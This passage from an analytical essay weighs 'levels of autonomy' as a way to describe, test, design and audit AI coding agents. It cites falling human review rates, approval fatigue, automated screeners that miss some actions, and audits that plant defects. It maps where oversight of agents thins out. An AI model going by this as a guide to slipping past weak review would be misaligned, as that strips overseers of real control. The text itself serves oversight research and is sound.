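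The evidence on failures is much weaker. The share of pull requests the company did not merge rose from 9 to 15 per cent, so "essentially flat" is a generous description of the merge rate. A company also reverses a bad change only if somebody notices the problem. Suppose 10 of a company's first 100 changes have serious defects and people discover 4. Of its next 200 changes, 40 have serious defects and people discover 8. The company reverses 4 per cent of its changes both times, although the share with serious defects has doubled.

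There is some reason to worry about this, because human review became less common as output grew. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. However, the number of pull requests roughly tripled, so on these figures people still reviewed more of them than before.

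He and colleagues also looked for an increase in bug fixes soon after AI-written changes and found none. They conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, and acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They didn't record how far each developer let the AI act alone, or take the AI away to see how well developers managed without it, so the study doesn't test whether higher levels make recovery worse.

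### Levels as a shared vocabulary

People can agree on an agent's level if the scale is coarse enough. In Wang and colleagues' study, two researchers independently classed the autonomy in 139 incidents as low or high. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.95 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect. Shared levels can also make studies easier to combine, as they did for the 41 studies of driving at Level 2.

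But those two researchers had developed the definitions together and had only two levels to choose from. Across studies of agents, the same label can have opposite meanings. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests with simulated users, A4 gives the person more influence than A3, while on the scales of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel and of Zheng and colleagues, a higher A number gives the agent more freedom.

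*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) uses "high autonomy" for a brief, vague request and "low autonomy" for a detailed one. Its agent passed 34 of 49 checkpoints with detailed requests and 24 with vague ones. The agent did better with detailed requests because it had better instructions, but the autonomy labels could lead a reader to credit closer supervision.

Levels are therefore good enough for conversation if the speaker names both the scale and the action, as in "the shop's agent is at Level 5 for commands on the 1978 scale". But saying that the agent asks before running commands is just as precise and doesn't refer to a scale.

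### Levels as an experimental variable

The case for levels is strongest in experiments, because a few ordered versions of an agent are much easier to compare than every possible design. Because the plan-and-action experiment varied the two stages separately, it showed where people helped and where they did harm.

Researchers could test the trade-off with three versions of the shop's coding agent. The first would suggest each edit, the second would make the edits but ask before running commands, and the third would do everything and publish unless someone vetoed it. After several hours of correct work, each version would introduce one silent defect. The researchers would record how fast people worked before the defect, whether they caught it, and how well they finished the job with the agent switched off.

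This would need about 80 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference if 40 per cent of people caught the defect with one version and 20 per cent with another. Simulated users would be cheaper, and *HAS-Bench* used these to identify 13 tasks that succeeded at A3 but failed when the user had more influence at A4. Simulated users can reveal badly timed or distracting interventions, but they can't show whether a real person's attention drifts after three hours.

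The effect of a level is hard to isolate because changing the level usually changes other things too. The version that asks before running commands also gives the developer more to read and interrupts her own work more often. If she catches more defects, the cause could be her authority to refuse commands or the fact that she saw them. The researchers could separate these explanations by adding a version that shows every command without asking for approval. They should also report the results for each action, since Jamieson and Skraaning's experience with nuclear plants suggests that a single level for a whole job may not mean much.

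### Levels as a design guide

Some users must now either approve every step or let the agent finish alone, and Wang and colleagues conclude that they need controls in between. A scale can help a design team find such controls. For example, a team that had considered only the two extremes might see from Feng and colleagues' roles that the user could also edit the plan or take over part of the work.

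The scale becomes a problem when the team uses it to choose a level. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that scales based on user roles miss the mental demands of each role. An approver has to judge each decision as an expert, keep track of a plan with many steps, remember what the agent has done and foresee side effects. The approver's role may be harder to do well than the collaborator's, even though it sounds like less work.

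Two agents with the same approval rule can also require very different judgments from the user. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in current products show only the raw command on one line. Others ask the user to approve a whole plan, or add an explanation of the risk. One Level 5 agent could show the developer at the shop a line of code she doesn't understand, while another Level 5 agent could tell her that the command will change 3,000 payment records and that she has a day to undo it.

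Choosing a lower level of automation can even reduce supervision. Suppose a team worried about mistakes makes its agent ask before every action, and the user gets 200 requests in a session. At ten seconds each, answering them takes 33 minutes. If she turns on automatic approval after a few days, the agent then runs with less supervision than one that asked five times a session. This is an inference, but it fits Anthropic's data on experienced users and the file reports, and *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue instead of growing trust.

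The programmer Simon Willison thinks Claude Code's auto mode, in which software screens the agent's actions, is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. He also points out that in a test, the software would have failed to stop 11 per cent of the actions. A team has to compare that rate with the share its own users would miss, and it can't get either number from the agent's level.

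Interdependence analysis gives a team more guidance here than levels do, because it starts from what the developer needs to see and change before she can judge the repair. Nobody has shown that either approach produces safer agents. Until someone does, a sensible team would use levels to list its options, then test the likely ones with real users and planted mistakes.

### Levels as a basis for rules and audits

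Rules need categories that people can write down and check, and levels are an easy way to provide them. A company can require human approval before any agent publishes code, and an auditor can confirm from the logs that someone clicked to approve each time. Without such a rule, each team would decide for itself whether to require approval, probably under deadline pressure. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would let outsiders check this limit.

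But a certificate describes the agent as its developer supplied it, and users can change the settings. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, yet experienced users turn manual approval off in over 40 per cent of sessions. An auditor who looked only at the default would wrongly conclude that users approved each action in those sessions.

Even when a person approves the work, they may check little of it. At the company that doubled its output, about half of all pull requests received approval without a written comment. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people closed most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI without explicit review.

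*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a less uniform pattern in 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 points lower. This gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. For a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 per cent before AI agents were in use to below 30 per cent, or to about 40 per cent in projects that stayed active throughout. Because this group's rate was already low before agents, they can't explain all of the difference from other contributors.

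A rule would therefore work better if it named the actions that need approval, the systems the agent may reach, and the evidence that people are checking its work. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. The audit paper's title suggests also testing whether people still understand the work they have automated.

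An auditor could also plant known defects, as Dissanayake and colleagues did. If two companies both require approval before publishing, but reviewers catch nine of ten planted defects at one and three of ten at the other, the first is better protected even though both are at the same level. The auditor would have to remove the missed defects before they reached customers, and avoid announcing the test, because reviewers who expect a planted defect will look harder than usual.
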